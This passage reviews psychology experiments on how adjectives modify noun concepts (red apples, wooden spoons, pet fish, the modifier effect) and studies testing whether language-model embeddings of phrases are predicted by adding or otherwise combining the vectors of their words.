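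Other adjectives do not fit the model at all. "Upside-down" describes orientation, an attribute that the prototype of "fruit" probably lacks. "Fake" changes an apple's texture, taste and origin but leaves its colour and shape roughly the same, and the model has no rule for which attributes change.

### Tests with fruit and vegetables

To test the model on real concepts, Smith and colleagues needed votes and diagnosticities that did not come from typicality ratings. In their first study, 30 students listed properties of 15 fruits and another 30 listed properties of 15 vegetables, with 90 seconds for each item. The number of students who mentioned a value became its votes, and the researchers averaged these over the items to get prototypes of "fruit" and "vegetable" with 25 attributes each. They calculated each attribute's diagnosticity with a statistic for how well its values separated fruits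 from vegetables. A third group of 30 rated the items from 0 to 10 as examples of "fruit" or "vegetable", and of each noun combined with "red", "white", "round" and "long".

The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged about .70 over the ten concepts and .88 over the four vegetable phrases. The model did badly on "long fruit" and "white fruit", for which 11 of the 15 fruits got ratings below 2, leaving little variation to predict. Participants rated coconut, apple and pear as the best "white fruits". These are white inside, even though the instructions asked about outside colour. Watermelon, which is red inside, got 5.44 as a "red fruit". Smith and colleagues attributed the failure on "white fruit" to their choice of items. The ratings also suggest that the noun helps to determine which attribute the adjective changes, as in Baroni and Zamparelli's example of the red watermelon.

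The next two studies, with 30 students each, used only "red" and "round" and added ratings for the adjectives alone. The third study also mixed some vegetables in with the fruits and some fruits in with the vegetables, to make the items more varied. Average correlations for the phrases were .94 and .81. People evidently considered the noun as well as the adjective when they judged a "red vegetable". In the third study, their ratings for the phrase correlated .72 with ratings for "red" and .54 with ratings for "vegetable", each after controlling for the other.

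The fourth study added adverbs, with three groups of 30 students. In the extended model, an adverb multiplies the votes on the adjective's value. "Very" multiplies them by more than 1, "slightly" by a fraction, and "non" by zero or a negative number. The best fit for "non" was about −0.6, which gives a nonred fruit negative votes for red. Lemons scored 9.44 as a "nonred fruit" and strawberries 0.34. In terms of vectors, an adverb stretches, shrinks or reverses what the adjective contributed. The average correlation for phrases with "red" and "round" was .91 without an adverb, .76 with one and .56 with two. The model did worst on "slightly", partly because ratings for it hardly varied. The students also agreed less with each other about phrases with two adverbs.

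These fits are good for a model whose votes came from a different task, but they are weaker evidence for some of its parts. The weights b and c almost always stayed at the fitting program's starting values, .50 and .20, so the fits give little independent support for those values. The factor by which an adjective raised diagnosticity ranged from 2.7 to more than 39. More importantly, the studies hardly tested the assumption that an adjective changes only one attribute. They used colours and simple shapes, and a correlation over 15 items could stay high even if "red" also shifted a fruit's sweetness a little.

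### Spoons, clouds and boomerangs

Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, tested that assumption with nouns whose attributes tend to go together. They gave each of 20 nouns two pairs of opposite adjectives, such as small/large and wooden/metal for "spoon". Twenty-five students rated how typical one phrase was of another, for example how typical a small spoon is of a wooden spoon.

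| | As a "spoon" | As a "metal spoon" | As a "wooden spoon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small spoon | 7.58 | 7.75 | 2.33 |
| Large spoon | 5.42 | 4.67 | 7.25 |

Small spoons are more typical than large ones, but among wooden spoons the order reverses. The selective modification model cannot produce this reversal. Its similarity score is a sum over attributes, and a small spoon and a large one differ only in size. "Wooden" changes the votes and weight for material but not those for size, so the difference between the two spoons' scores must be the same for "wooden spoon" as for "spoon". Interpreting the rating scale differently cannot remove the problem, because the order of the ratings reverses.

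Nineteen of the 20 nouns had at least one violation of this kind. Medin and Shoben derived six such constraints on the order of the ratings for each noun, and the data violated them 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random ratings. The results show that an adjective can change attributes it does not name, but they do not measure how common these violations are in everyday phrases, because Medin and Shoben picked adjectives that they expected to be correlated.

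In a vector, "wooden" therefore changes the entries for size as well as those for material. The additive account could still explain the spoons if "wooden" made everything larger, but the other nouns make this less plausible. Large dogs were more typical of ferocious dogs (7.25) than of timid ones (2.00), and large birds were more typical of songless birds (6.17) than of singing ones (2.83). A fixed vector for "large" would have to include ferocity and silence as well as wood, and the account would need some way to avoid adding ferocity to spoons. Medin and Shoben also point out that larger animals often live longer, while larger dogs live shorter lives, so one fixed vector would have to both raise and lower lifespan.

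Their second experiment tested whether the similarity between adjectives depends on the noun. Forty-six students saw three phrases with the same noun, such as "white cloud", "grey cloud" and "black cloud", and chose the most similar and least similar pairs. Each of the 16 sets of three adjectives was used with three nouns, but each student saw a set with only one of them. For hair, 73% chose white and grey as the most similar pair, compared with 43% for clouds. The rest chose grey and black. With about 15 students per noun, the majority for clouds was only two people, but choices shifted by at least 20 percentage points between nouns in 13 of the 16 sets.

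This result breaks the assumption that an adjective names the same value whatever the noun is. Under addition,

(grey + cloud) − (white + cloud) = grey − white

and the noun cancels. The distance between the two phrases is then the same for hair as for clouds, and so is the order of the three distances. The overwriting model has the same difficulty.

One possible reply is that the adjectives' vectors could stay fixed, with the noun affecting only how people compare them. Medin and Shoben discuss this for brass, gold and silver. Half the students found brass and gold railings the most similar pair, while 66% chose gold and silver for coins. Metals differ in both colour and value, and people may care about colour in a railing and value in a coin. This is harder to argue for white, grey and black, which seem to lie on one scale, because stretching a single scale does not change which two points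 are closest. Medin and Shoben give a causal explanation, that white and grey hair come with age and grey and black clouds come with storms. If that is right, "grey" moves "hair" towards old age and "cloud" towards rain, so the direction of the change depends on the noun.

The third experiment tested properties that are equally common in two concepts but matter more to one of them. Most people think of almost all bananas and boomerangs as curved, for example. Medin and Shoben selected 15 adjectives and paired each with two nouns, using combinations that at least 20 of 24 students said occur in no more than one in a hundred cases. Another 14 students then rated from 0 to 10 how much each unusual example still belonged to its category. A straight banana scored 3.79 and a straight boomerang 1.14, while a square cantaloupe scored 2.36 and a square basketball 0.21. In 14 of the 15 comparisons,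 more students gave the higher rating to the noun that Medin and Shoben had expected to be less affected by the change.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that votes and diagnosticity together describe how much a property matters. If votes stand for frequency, "curved" should have about the same share of them in both prototypes. A defender of the model could say that curvature is more diagnostic of boomerangs, but that kind of explanation seems less convincing for a yellow cherry (4.29) and yellow blood (1.86), or for a flying ostrich (2.00) and a flying whale (1.21). The defender could also say that Smith and colleagues counted how many people *mentioned* a property, and more people would probably mention the curve of a boomerang. Medin and Shoben accept this possibility but reply that such counts would then partly measure the importance they were meant to explain.

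In vector terms, changing the shape from curved to straight moves a boomerang further from its category than it moves a banana. A list of properties and their frequencies would not be enough to predict this difference. The representation would also need some information about how properties depend on each other, for instance that a boomerang comes back because of its shape.

### Memory or background knowledge

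Smith and colleagues responded to the spoon result by noting that most people have used wooden spoons and know that they are large, so the ratings may reflect memory and have little to do with combining concepts. Hampton agrees, and thinks it unfair to expect any theory of combination to predict facts of this kind. On this view, people may store a representation of a familiar phrase, as in the separate-unit account, and use a general rule only for new phrases. Smith and colleagues also suggest that people first quickly change the one attribute the adjective describes, then sometimes correct the result more slowly using what they know.

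The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to relying on memory in this way. They argued that a prototype learned from experience with a combination works like an idiom, and idioms cannot explain how people understand endless new phrases. They concluded that concepts are not prototypes. Laurence and Margolis reply that a concept could have a core that combines by rule and, in some cases, a prototype as well. This preserves the idea that meanings combine but does not explain how people form prototypes for phrases they have never heard.

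Medin and Shoben considered a version of the memory account in which people think of spoons they have seen, set aside those that are not wooden and notice that the rest are mostly large. This explains the spoons well but "school furniture" less well, since people accept a blackboard as school furniture but not as furniture, and so would not find it by searching through furniture. It also does not explain why straight boomerangs are worse examples of their category than straight bananas, since people have hardly any of either to remember.

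Gregory Murphy argued that people cannot combine concepts without general knowledge. To understand "apartment dog", they first have to work out that "apartment" refers to where the dog lives. They can then conclude that such a dog is probably smaller, quieter and better behaved than most. Smith and colleagues accepted the example but noted that cases like it usually combine two nouns, and they expected their model to handle many phrases with ordinary adjectives. Hampton's example of a "beach bicycle" is harder to explain by memory, because people who have never seen one suppose that it has wide tyres. They infer this emergent property from what they know about wheels and sand.

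If Murphy is right, the function f_A in the modification account needs as input both the noun's list of properties and knowledge of how those properties cause and constrain each other. This makes a general rule difficult to write down. Hampton sees this difficulty as the main weakness of theories that rely on background knowledge, because the richer the representation of each concept, the more each phrase seems to need its own rule.

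## Property judgements: what people add, drop and doubt

Typicality ratings show that an adjective changes how well an instance fits a concept, but they only indirectly indicate which properties have changed. Psychologists have also asked people directly what properties a combination has. Their standard example is the pet fish, which comes from the same 1981 paper by Osherson and Smith as the striped apple. A guppy is a poor example of a pet, because people can't stroke it, and a poor example of a fish, because people don't eat it. Yet it seems to be a very good example of a pet fish.

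### Properties kept, lost and gained

Hampton, in *The combination of prototype concepts*, explains the guppy by comparing a few attributes:

| Attribute | Pet | Fish | Pet fish | Guppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | home | sea, lake or river | home | home |
| Eaten | no | often | no | no |
| Breathing | lungs | gills | gills | gills |
| Limbs | four legs | fins | fins | fins |

The guppy shares two values with "pet", two with "fish" and all four with "pet fish". Combining all the properties of "pet" and "fish" would give a pet fish both lungs and gills, so people must drop some properties from each.

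This table is only an illustration, but Hampton had tested the idea in experiments published in 1987. He used pairs of categories such as sports and games, or pets and birds. Some people listed properties of each category and of their combination, as in "sports which are also games". Others then rated how important each property was for each category and for the combination, on a scale from necessarily true of all possible examples to necessarily false of all.

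Much of the result fitted a simple rule. If a property had importance a for one category and b for the other, its importance for the combination was roughly

w₁a + w₂b

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are the same for every property. The predictions correlated about .8 with the actual ratings, so this rule accounted for about 64% of the variance. It is a version of the additive account, and it works fairly well. The weights were often unequal. Birds, for example, counted for more than pets, and sports for more than games. The stronger category in a pair also tended to have more properties that people rated as important.

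Some exceptions to the rule were systematic. If people considered a property necessary for one of the categories, they almost always considered it necessary for the combination too, and the same was true of impossible properties. An average cannot produce this pattern. Pets do not need gills, so averaging would make gills less important for pet fish than for fish.

People also dropped properties of one category that clashed with the other. For "pets which are birds", Hampton collected ratings of how consistent each distinctive property of one category was with the properties of the other. Singing, for example, fits life as a pet much better than migrating does. These ratings helped to predict a property's importance for the combination even after he controlled for its importance for each category. The two categories therefore interact, because the importance of a bird property depends partly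 on what the bird category is combined with.

Finally, people added a few properties. They said that pet birds talk and live in cages, but did not say this of pets or of birds. In a chapter on such properties, Hampton calls them emergent only if people neither list them for either concept nor judge them true of either. Talking was so clearly emergent that it broke the rule about impossible properties, since Hampton and Jönsson report that people judged it impossible for birds but possible for pet birds.

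Some emergent properties probably come from memory, since most people have seen a parrot in a cage. Others must come from reasoning. Hampton gives the example of someone who first hears of a pet skunk and supposes that a vet has operated on it, because a normal skunk would be hard to live with. In a pilot study, he asked people to imagine things that nobody has seen, such as a fish that is also a vehicle. Some imagined control wires in the fish's brain so that a driver could steer it, and others imagined training it to respond to signals. For a fruit that is also furniture, some people suggested replacing the furniture every week, and others suggested keeping the fruit alive on its vine so that it would not rot. People resolved the same conflict in different ways, so the two concepts alone cannot have determined the result.

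Hampton's composite prototype model organizes these findings into steps. People first pool the properties of both concepts. Necessary properties stay necessary, each other property is given roughly the average of its importance in the two concepts, and the least important drop out. People then use their knowledge of the world to remove conflicting properties, and may add others by inference or from examples they remember. Only these later steps need knowledge beyond the two lists of properties.

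### Members of the whole but not of a part

If people judge membership by similarity to a composite prototype, they should sometimes contradict themselves. Hampton and Jönsson show this with two artificial categories, A and B. Each category has three features, and an item needs at least two of them to belong. The composite prototype has all six features, and an item needs any four of them to belong to "A and B". An item with three A features and one B feature therefore belongs to "A and B" but not to B. Similarly, a very red apple that is not quite ripe might count as a "red ripe apple", because the extra redness makes up for the missing ripeness.

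Hampton's 1988 experiments found contradictions of this kind, which psychologists call overextension. People judged a list of activities as sports and as games, and later as "sports which are also games". They tended to say that chess was a game but not a sport, then accept it as a sport which is also a game. The results were essentially the same when different groups made the three judgements. A formula with an interaction term predicted 90–95% of the variance in an item's membership of the combination from its membership in the two categories. In a related study with negated phrases, most people in one group accepted a desk lamp as a household appliance that is furniture, and most people in another accepted it as a household appliance that is *not* furniture.

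Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, suspected that Hampton's method encouraged these answers. He used a single scale from −3 to +3, where the sign showed whether an item was a member and the number showed how typical or closely related it was. This may have led people to treat membership as a matter of similarity. People also change their minds between sessions, which would produce some contradictions even if they always followed logic.

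Chater and colleagues had a way to separate changes of mind from real overextension. Suppose someone calls an item a sport with probability s and a game with probability g, independently, and judges it afresh each time. If they follow logic, they accept it as both with probability sg in each session. The probability that they reject it from at least one category and later accept it in the combination is sg(1 − sg). The opposite error, called underextension, has the same probability. The two remain equal even if people remember some of their earlier answers. Changes of mind alone therefore cannot produce more overextensions than underextensions.

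The researchers then ran three versions of the experiment and a control. Each group had eight people, who judged 96 combinations of an item with a pair of categories:

| Task | Overextensions | Underextensions |
|---|---|---|
| Hampton's scale | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| Yes or no only | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Four options, including "just a game" | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| Control: single categories judged twice | 5.4% | 4.2% |

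The control group never saw a combination. The researchers used logic to combine the group's second set of answers, and the two kinds of error, overextension and underextension, were about equally common, as the proof predicts. In the other groups, overextensions were roughly three to five times as common as underextensions, so the effect is real, though smaller with the better methods.

Chater and colleagues explain overextension with the compensation hypothesis, that people apply each requirement more leniently when there are more of them. Someone casting a play who needs a tall, blond actor with a Scottish accent and a good memory may settle for average height. In a fourth experiment, with 36 people in three groups, there were 34 overextensions and 32 underextensions when people judged three categories separately. There were 53 overextensions and 19 underextensions when they judged two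 of the three together, and 117 overextensions and 27 underextensions when they judged all three together. The researchers regard their account as compatible with Hampton's. The main difference is that Hampton explains overextension by a change in the stored properties, while they emphasise a search for the best fit.

Overextension is weaker evidence against the additive account than it may appear. In the artificial example, the composite prototype is a plain sum of two lists, so an item's score is its number of A features plus its number of B features. The contradiction arises from applying one cutoff to the total instead of one to each part. The guppy is harder for a plain sum to explain, but cases in which an item belongs more to the combination than to either part turned out to be rare. Chater and colleagues found them in 3% of their data, and according to Hampton and Jönsson, Gert Storms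 and colleagues found that the guppy is not one of them.

### How quickly people check a property

If people start with the noun's usual properties and then revise them, they should confirm those properties faster than new ones. Springer and Murphy tested this in 1992 by timing how quickly people judged whether sentences were true. *On prototypes as defaults* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2007) reports that people in that study were faster to confirm that boiled celery is soft than that it is green, even though celery is green before it is boiled and becomes soft only through boiling. The new property seemed to come first, as if people had built the combination without using the noun's prototype.

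The delay could also occur because the sentence sounds odd. Estes and Glucksberg (1999) found that people took longer to confirm that peeled apples are round than that peeled apples are white. Peeling has nothing to do with being round, so a speaker would have little reason to mention it. Hampton, Passanisi and Jönsson (2010) report in *The modifier effect and property mutability* that the difference reversed when the sentence was changed to "even peeled apples are round", where "even" gives a reason for mentioning the peeling.

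In 2006 Murphy returned to the question with McElree and Ochoa. They made people respond at fixed moments soon after the sentence and measured how accuracy rose with time, which gave people less time to wonder why anyone would say such a thing. The noun's properties became available significantly earlier than the new ones. This is the stronger study, and its result fits the idea that people begin with the noun's prototype and then change it.

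### Do prototypes compose?

Fodor and Lepore also made a more general argument against prototypes. People can understand endlessly many new phrases, and anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". The usual explanation is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole is completely determined by the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. In *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish* (1996), they argued that prototypes violate this principle. A goldfish is not a typical fish or a typical pet, but it is a typical pet fish, and how well it fits "pet" and "fish" separately does not determine how well it fits "pet fish". They concluded that concepts cannot be prototypes, because concepts must be compositional.

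They added that many complex concepts have no prototype. "Isn't a cat" has a definite meaning, but there is no typical example of something that isn't a cat, or of something that is "pink if it's square".

On Fodor's own view, a concept is a symbol without internal structure that stands for a class of things. The concept "blue apple" consists of the symbols for "blue" and "apple", joined by the grammar of the phrase, and it guarantees only that the thing is blue and an apple. People work out anything else they believe about blue apples afterwards, from their knowledge of the world. This resembles the additive account because neither part changes when the two combine, but Fodor's symbols carry no list of properties to add up.

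Defenders of prototypes have replied to the objection that some concepts lack them. Kamp and Partee suggested that "cat" and "not a cat" could share a prototype, and that people judge whether something is "not a cat" by how little it resembles a cat. Hampton and Jönsson add that a prototype is a set of weighted properties and need not correspond to a best example. They think that even "not a cat" acquires such properties in a context such as a conversation about pets or Christmas presents. Nobody has claimed that every concept is a prototype, and the square root of −1 clearly isn't one.

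The pet fish argument is harder to answer. Kamp and Partee responded by separating membership from typicality, so that membership can follow strict rules of combination while typicality does not. Hampton and Jönsson instead concede that prototypes are not strictly compositional. They propose the weaker principle that the contents of the parts and the way they are combined, *together with general knowledge*, determine the content of the whole. On this view, rules govern how prototypes combine, and background knowledge adjusts the result.

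They argue that this weaker principle is enough to explain what compositionality was supposed to explain. People can understand endlessly many phrases as long as they can apply a rule again to its own output, as in "apartment dog", "apartment dog coat" and "apartment dog coat cleaner". Prototypes might also explain why the pattern has limits. "Ice cream loves Mary" is much harder to understand than "Mary loves ice cream". A concept of love that includes what sorts of things can love would explain this difference, but a structureless symbol would not.

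Hampton and Jönsson acknowledge the danger that a theory with too much general knowledge in it predicts nothing. But Fodor's theory also relies on general knowledge, at a second stage that he and his colleagues do not describe. So both sides agree that people use both concepts, the grammar, and their knowledge of the world. They disagree about whether the noun's usual properties pass to the phrase automatically, before people reason about it, and this can be tested.

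### The modifier effect

In *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults* (2007), Connolly, Fodor, Gleitman and Gleitman tested whether people assume by default that a modified noun keeps the noun's typical properties. If so, people should believe that baby ducks have webbed feet as firmly as they believe that ducks do, unless being a baby gives them a reason not to. The researchers took 40 nouns, each with a typical property, and wrote four versions of every sentence, with no modifier, one typical modifier, one unusual modifier or two unusual modifiers. They chose unusual modifiers that had no bearing on the property. People rated how likely each sentence was to be true, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

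Jönsson and Hampton (2011), in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, repeated the experiment with the same 160 sentences and 29 students in London. The average ratings in the two studies were very close:

| Example sentence | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks have webbed feet | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Quacking ducks have webbed feet | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Baby ducks have webbed feet | 6.91 | 6.59 |
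| Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet | 6.48 | 6.27 |

This fall in ratings is called the modifier effect. The numbers are averages over all 40 nouns, and the ducks are one example. Each drop was statistically significant in the original study, but the last was not significant in the replication.

Connolly and colleagues concluded that people do not treat the noun's prototype as a default, and that doing so would be a bad policy because each added modifier takes the phrase further from the cases they know. In their 2007 comment, Jönsson and Hampton replied that the policy is sensible. If 90% of ravens are black and "jungle" picks out ravens in a way unrelated to colour, the best estimate for jungle ravens is still 90%. But a small group can easily differ from the whole, so it is reasonable to be less confident in the estimate, especially for unusual modifiers, which pick out smaller groups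 than typical ones. Jönsson and Hampton doubt that people reason this way, but they argue that lower ratings are compatible with inheriting the property.

They also denied that prototype models predict equal ratings. In the selective modification model, an adjective increases the weight of one attribute and so reduces the relative weight of all the others. In the composite prototype model, averaging weakens any property of the noun that the modifier lacks. Both models therefore predict a modifier effect if people's likelihood ratings follow these weights. But neither explains why the effect is larger for unusual modifiers. "Red" and "blue" would increase the weight of an apple's colour equally, and so would reduce the relative weight of "round" by the same amount.

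The better evidence for inheritance is the pattern of the ratings. If people ignored the noun's prototype, properties they rated highly for the noun would be no more likely than others to get high ratings for the phrase. In the replication, the ratings for the 40 plain sentences correlated .41 with those for the versions with one unusual modifier and .42 with those for the versions with two. The correlation for typical modifiers was .26 and not significant. These correlations are moderate, but they could not have been very high because the reliability of the ratings was only about .6.

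In their second experiment, Jönsson and Hampton showed 40 students the plain and modified sentences side by side and asked which was more likely to be true, or whether they were equally likely. "Equally likely" was the most common answer for every kind of modifier (69% for typical modifiers, 62% for one unusual modifier and 60% for two). When the modifier was unusual, students who saw a difference nearly always chose the plain sentence (95% for one modifier and 93% for two). So the drop in average ratings seems to come from a minority of judgements, although the three-way choice may also have missed small differences that a ten-point scale would pick up.

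The students then had to explain their choices. In 45% of the explanations for preferring the plain sentence, they called the modifier pointless. One student wrote that all penguins live in cold climates, so there is no reason to single out the flightless ones. This reason concerns which sentence is better to say, and several students added that they could also have answered "equally likely". Another 19% of the explanations used background knowledge, for example that an edible catfish has probably lost its whiskers. Only 14% expressed simple uncertainty, for example that doves are generally white but Brazil could have black ones. For unusual modifiers, such uncertainty accounted for less than 7% of all decisions.

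Explanations people give afterwards may not match their original reasons, and a side-by-side comparison probably draws attention to unnecessary words. But if the explanations are roughly right, much of the modifier effect has little to do with how people represent concepts such as ducks.

### Doubts about unfamiliar kinds

Hampton and colleagues looked for the source of the remaining doubt by testing properties that differ in how easily people can imagine them changed. A raven could be brown without much else about it changing, but without wings it could not fly, roost in trees or find food in the usual way. If people modify a prototype that includes these dependencies, an unusual modifier should reduce their confidence that ravens are black more than their confidence that ravens have wings.

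In an experiment with 36 students, an unusual modifier lowered the ratings by 1.5 points on average, and the drop was almost the same for both kinds of property. The researchers then tested 72 students with added statements about what kind of thing the noun names, such as "pigeons are birds". Ratings for these statements fell by as much as the others when the noun was modified, as in "solitary pigeons". Another 72 students, who chose between labels instead of numbers, called such statements "necessary" 63% of the time for plain nouns but only 47% of the time for modified ones.

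This result is strange on any of the theories. On Fodor's view, people can be sure only that a solitary pigeon is a pigeon, and they know that pigeons are birds. Hampton and colleagues conclude that people were doubtful about the phrase itself. Many English phrases do not mean what they seem to. Poison ivy is not ivy and a nest egg is not an egg, so a reader who sees "jungle ravens" without context may wonder whether they are really ravens.

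Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, 32 people rated the modified and unmodified versions of each sentence in the same booklet. The modifier effect was 1.43 points when the modified version came first and 0.53 when it came second. In the other, half of 80 students first read a short passage about each subject, for example on how Tibetan pigeons raise their young. The passages did not mention the properties being rated, but made clear that each phrase named a real kind. Among these students, the modifier lowered ratings for statements like "pigeons are birds" by only 0.2 points, which was not significant, while ratings for changeable properties, such as living in parks, still fell by 0.8. Without the passages, the drops were 0.6 and 0.9 respectively.

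The last experiment is not conclusive, because the students who read passages also expected a memory test and the difference between the two conditions was not itself statistically significant. It does suggest that the modifier effect has two parts. Much of it seems to be low confidence in an unfamiliar phrase, which affects every statement about the phrase alike. The rest seems to be a more specific doubt about properties that could easily be different, and this doubt remains when people accept that the kind exists.

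On average, people are less confident that a noun's properties hold once an adjective is added, though their ratings for the noun still partly predict their ratings for the phrase. This contradicts the simplest additive account, in which people keep all of the noun's properties at full strength and add the adjective's. An additive account could explain the average drop if each adjective lowered confidence in every property by a fixed amount. But the size of the drop depends on how typical the adjective is for the noun, which varies from noun to noun. "Flightless" is a typical modifier for penguins and an unusual one for doves, so it should lower confidence more for doves. None of these experiments compared the same adjective across nouns, which would be the most direct test.

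## Predicting a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words

The property experiments did not compare the same adjective across nouns, but this comparison is easy with a language model. Researchers take the model's vectors for "red", "ball" and "red ball" and look for a rule that computes the third from the first two. They fit the rule on some phrases, use it to predict the vectors of others, and measure how close the predictions are. They test on new phrases because a rule with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce the vectors of any phrases used to fit it. If the separate-unit account were true, even the best rule would fail on the new phrases.

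The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the predicted vector and the real one. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and it does not depend on their lengths.

### Vectors made from word counts

Researchers first tried such rules on vectors of word counts, in which each entry records how often a word occurs near some other word. Mitchell and Lapata (2010) illustrate the rules with the phrase "practical difficulty" and invented counts for five neighbouring words:

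| Neighbouring word | "practical" | "difficulty" | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| music | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| solution | 6 | 8 | 14 | 48 |
| economy | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| craft | 10 | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| reasonable | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Adding the vectors keeps "music" and "reasonable", while multiplying them removes both. Mitchell and Lapata objected that addition only blends two words, whereas a good rule would select and change particular aspects of each. A plain sum also ignores word order. In their 2008 experiments, they tested the rules against people's judgements of how similar sentences are, and multiplication did better than addition. This advantage depended on the kind of vector, since multiplication worked best with word counts but addition worked better with vectors based on the topics of documents.

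Baroni and Zamparelli made a more direct test by comparing predicted vectors with real ones. If a phrase is common enough, its real vector can be built by counting its neighbours as if it were a single word. They did this for many adjective-noun phrases and fitted each adjective's matrix to the resulting vectors. On phrases left out of the fitting, the matrices' predictions were closer to the real vectors than those from addition or multiplication. This favours the modification account for word-count vectors, since the adjective's effect depended on the noun and the rule extended to new nouns. But part of the advantage may come from having so many numbers to adjust.

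### Phrases of every kind

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, applied the test to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They took 823,000 phrases from a collection of text with marked grammatical structure and split each into a left and a right part, such as "recent" and "years" or "in" and "the marketplace". They then predicted the final-layer vector of each phrase from the vectors of its two parts, in four models that included GPT-2 and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. In most cases the best rule was an affine one,

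p = αu + βv + c

where α and β are two fitted numbers and c is a fitted constant vector. When they averaged BERT's vectors over all the tokens of a phrase, this rule reached a mean cosine of 0.907, compared with 0.821 for plain addition. A small neural network did no better than the affine rule, and entry-by-entry multiplication did so badly that they dropped it.

These cosines overstate how accurate the predictions are, because the vectors of such models all lie in a narrow cone and even unrelated phrases have high cosines. To correct for this, Liu and Neubig divided the error of each prediction by its error for a random phrase, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. On BERT's averaged vectors, the affine rule scored 0.21, while copying the right part's vector and ignoring the left part scored 0.22. The gap was wider on GPT-2's averaged vectors, where the scores were 0.35 and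 0.42. The right part often makes up most of the phrase, as "the marketplace" does in "in the marketplace", so a good prediction may show little more than that a phrase's vector is similar to the vector of its longer part.

They also asked three people to rate how well the meanings of about 1,000 phrases, including some idioms, follow from their parts. "Population growth" was rated near the top and "gravy train" near the bottom. The ratings were barely correlated with how well the affine rule fitted each phrase (between −.05 and .19). When an idiom was compared with an ordinary phrase of the same grammatical form, the rule fitted the idiom worse at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If a rule predicts the vector for "gravy train" about as well as the vector for a literal phrase, we can learn little about meaning from its success, and the vectors may mostly record which words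 are present.

### Six rules and four embedding models

The fullest comparison of rules on recent models is by Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*. Three of their four models were text-embedding products from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can search for texts with similar meanings. The fourth was BERT. They began with 8,956 English compound words, such as "bookstore", "hamstring" and "hotdog", and predicted each compound's vector from the vectors u and v of its two words. The mean cosines were:

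| Rule | Formula | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | u + v | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Weighted addition | αu + βv | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Dilation | (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.891 |
| Multiplication | u_i v_i for each entry | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.610 |
| Ridge regression | Au + Bv + c | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.932 |
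| Neural network | two hidden layers | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.932 |

Dilation stretches the second word's vector by a factor λ along the direction of the first. Ridge regression fits two matrices while penalising large entries. Over the three newer models, ridge regression was the best method, with an average of 0.868. Plain addition, which has no parameters to fit, averaged 0.772, or 89% of that.

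Ridge regression has the general additive form, so both results that Nagar and colleagues emphasise support the additive account. Dilation differs slightly from that form because the amount of u in its prediction grows with the similarity of the two words, but it predicted no better than fixed weights did.

The evidence against other kinds of interaction is weaker. Multiplying entry by entry makes sense for word counts, which are never negative. But the entries of an embedding can have either sign, and multiplying two entries of −0.5 gives +0.25, which loses the sign that both words share. The failure of entry-by-entry multiplication therefore doesn't rule out the general multiplicative rule, p = Cuv, which can weight any product of two entries in any way and was not among the six. The neural network could also represent interactions, but its second hidden layer had only 128 units, so its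 predictions could vary in at most 128 directions, while an OpenAI vector has 3,072 entries.

Ridge regression's lead is also uncertain. Nagar and colleagues describe splitting the compounds into training and test sets only for the neural network. For OpenAI's vectors, ridge regression had 6,144 inputs and fewer than 9,000 compounds to fit, so its scores would be too high if they were measured on those same compounds. Plain addition doesn't have this problem because it has no parameters to fit.

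### New compounds and coloured papayas

Nagar and colleagues recombined the words into 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough" and "widowrise", to test whether the models had memorised familiar ones. With Mistral's vectors, the mean cosine for addition was 0.862 on the new compounds and 0.854 on the real ones. For ridge regression, the means were 0.925 and 0.914. The other models gave similar results. A model that relied on a separate unit for each compound would have none for "zoodough", so these results are good evidence against the separate-unit account for these vectors.

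It is less impressive as evidence of understanding, because a model probably receives "zoodough" as pieces such as "zoo" and "dough", and an invented word has no established meaning that could differ from those of its parts. Among the real compounds, addition fitted somewhat better in the newer models when people thought the meaning was easy to predict from the two words (correlations of .22 to .28), but not in BERT (−.11). The newer models' vectors therefore slightly separate transparent compounds from opaque ones, which the older models in Liu and Neubig's study hardly did.

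The two words in a compound such as "waterfall" or "dumbbell" are related in a way peculiar to that compound, which makes compounds an odd test of modified concepts. Nagar and colleagues therefore also combined 25 adjectives for colours, materials, sizes and shapes with 25 nouns, giving 625 phrases, including unlikely ones such as "metal papaya". They tested only plain addition on these phrases, and the mean cosines were 0.921 for Google, 0.893 for Mistral, 0.703 for OpenAI and 0.838 for BERT.

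For comparison, they measured how close other vectors were to the vector of a phrase like "red ball". With Google's and Mistral's vectors, "red-colored ball" was closest, followed by the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball". The sum was closer than the sentence "ball is red-colored", and much closer than either word alone. With OpenAI's vectors, the sum was not clearly closer than the sentence.

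If the vectors for "red" and "ball" are equally long, their sum is equally similar to both. But in Mistral's embeddings, phrases with "beige", "maroon" or "magenta" were more similar to the adjective, while phrases with "watermelon" or "papaya" were more similar to the noun. This could be due to an interaction between the words, but it could also happen without one if, for example, "magenta" contributes a longer fixed vector than "green" does.

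Nagar and colleagues reported only the cosines, but they could also have run a stricter test. They paired every adjective with every noun, so the four-phrase comparison was possible for thousands of sets (for example, "red apple", "brown apple", "red banana" and "brown banana"). This comparison would have measured the interaction without assuming that "red" contributes the same vector in a phrase as it has on its own.

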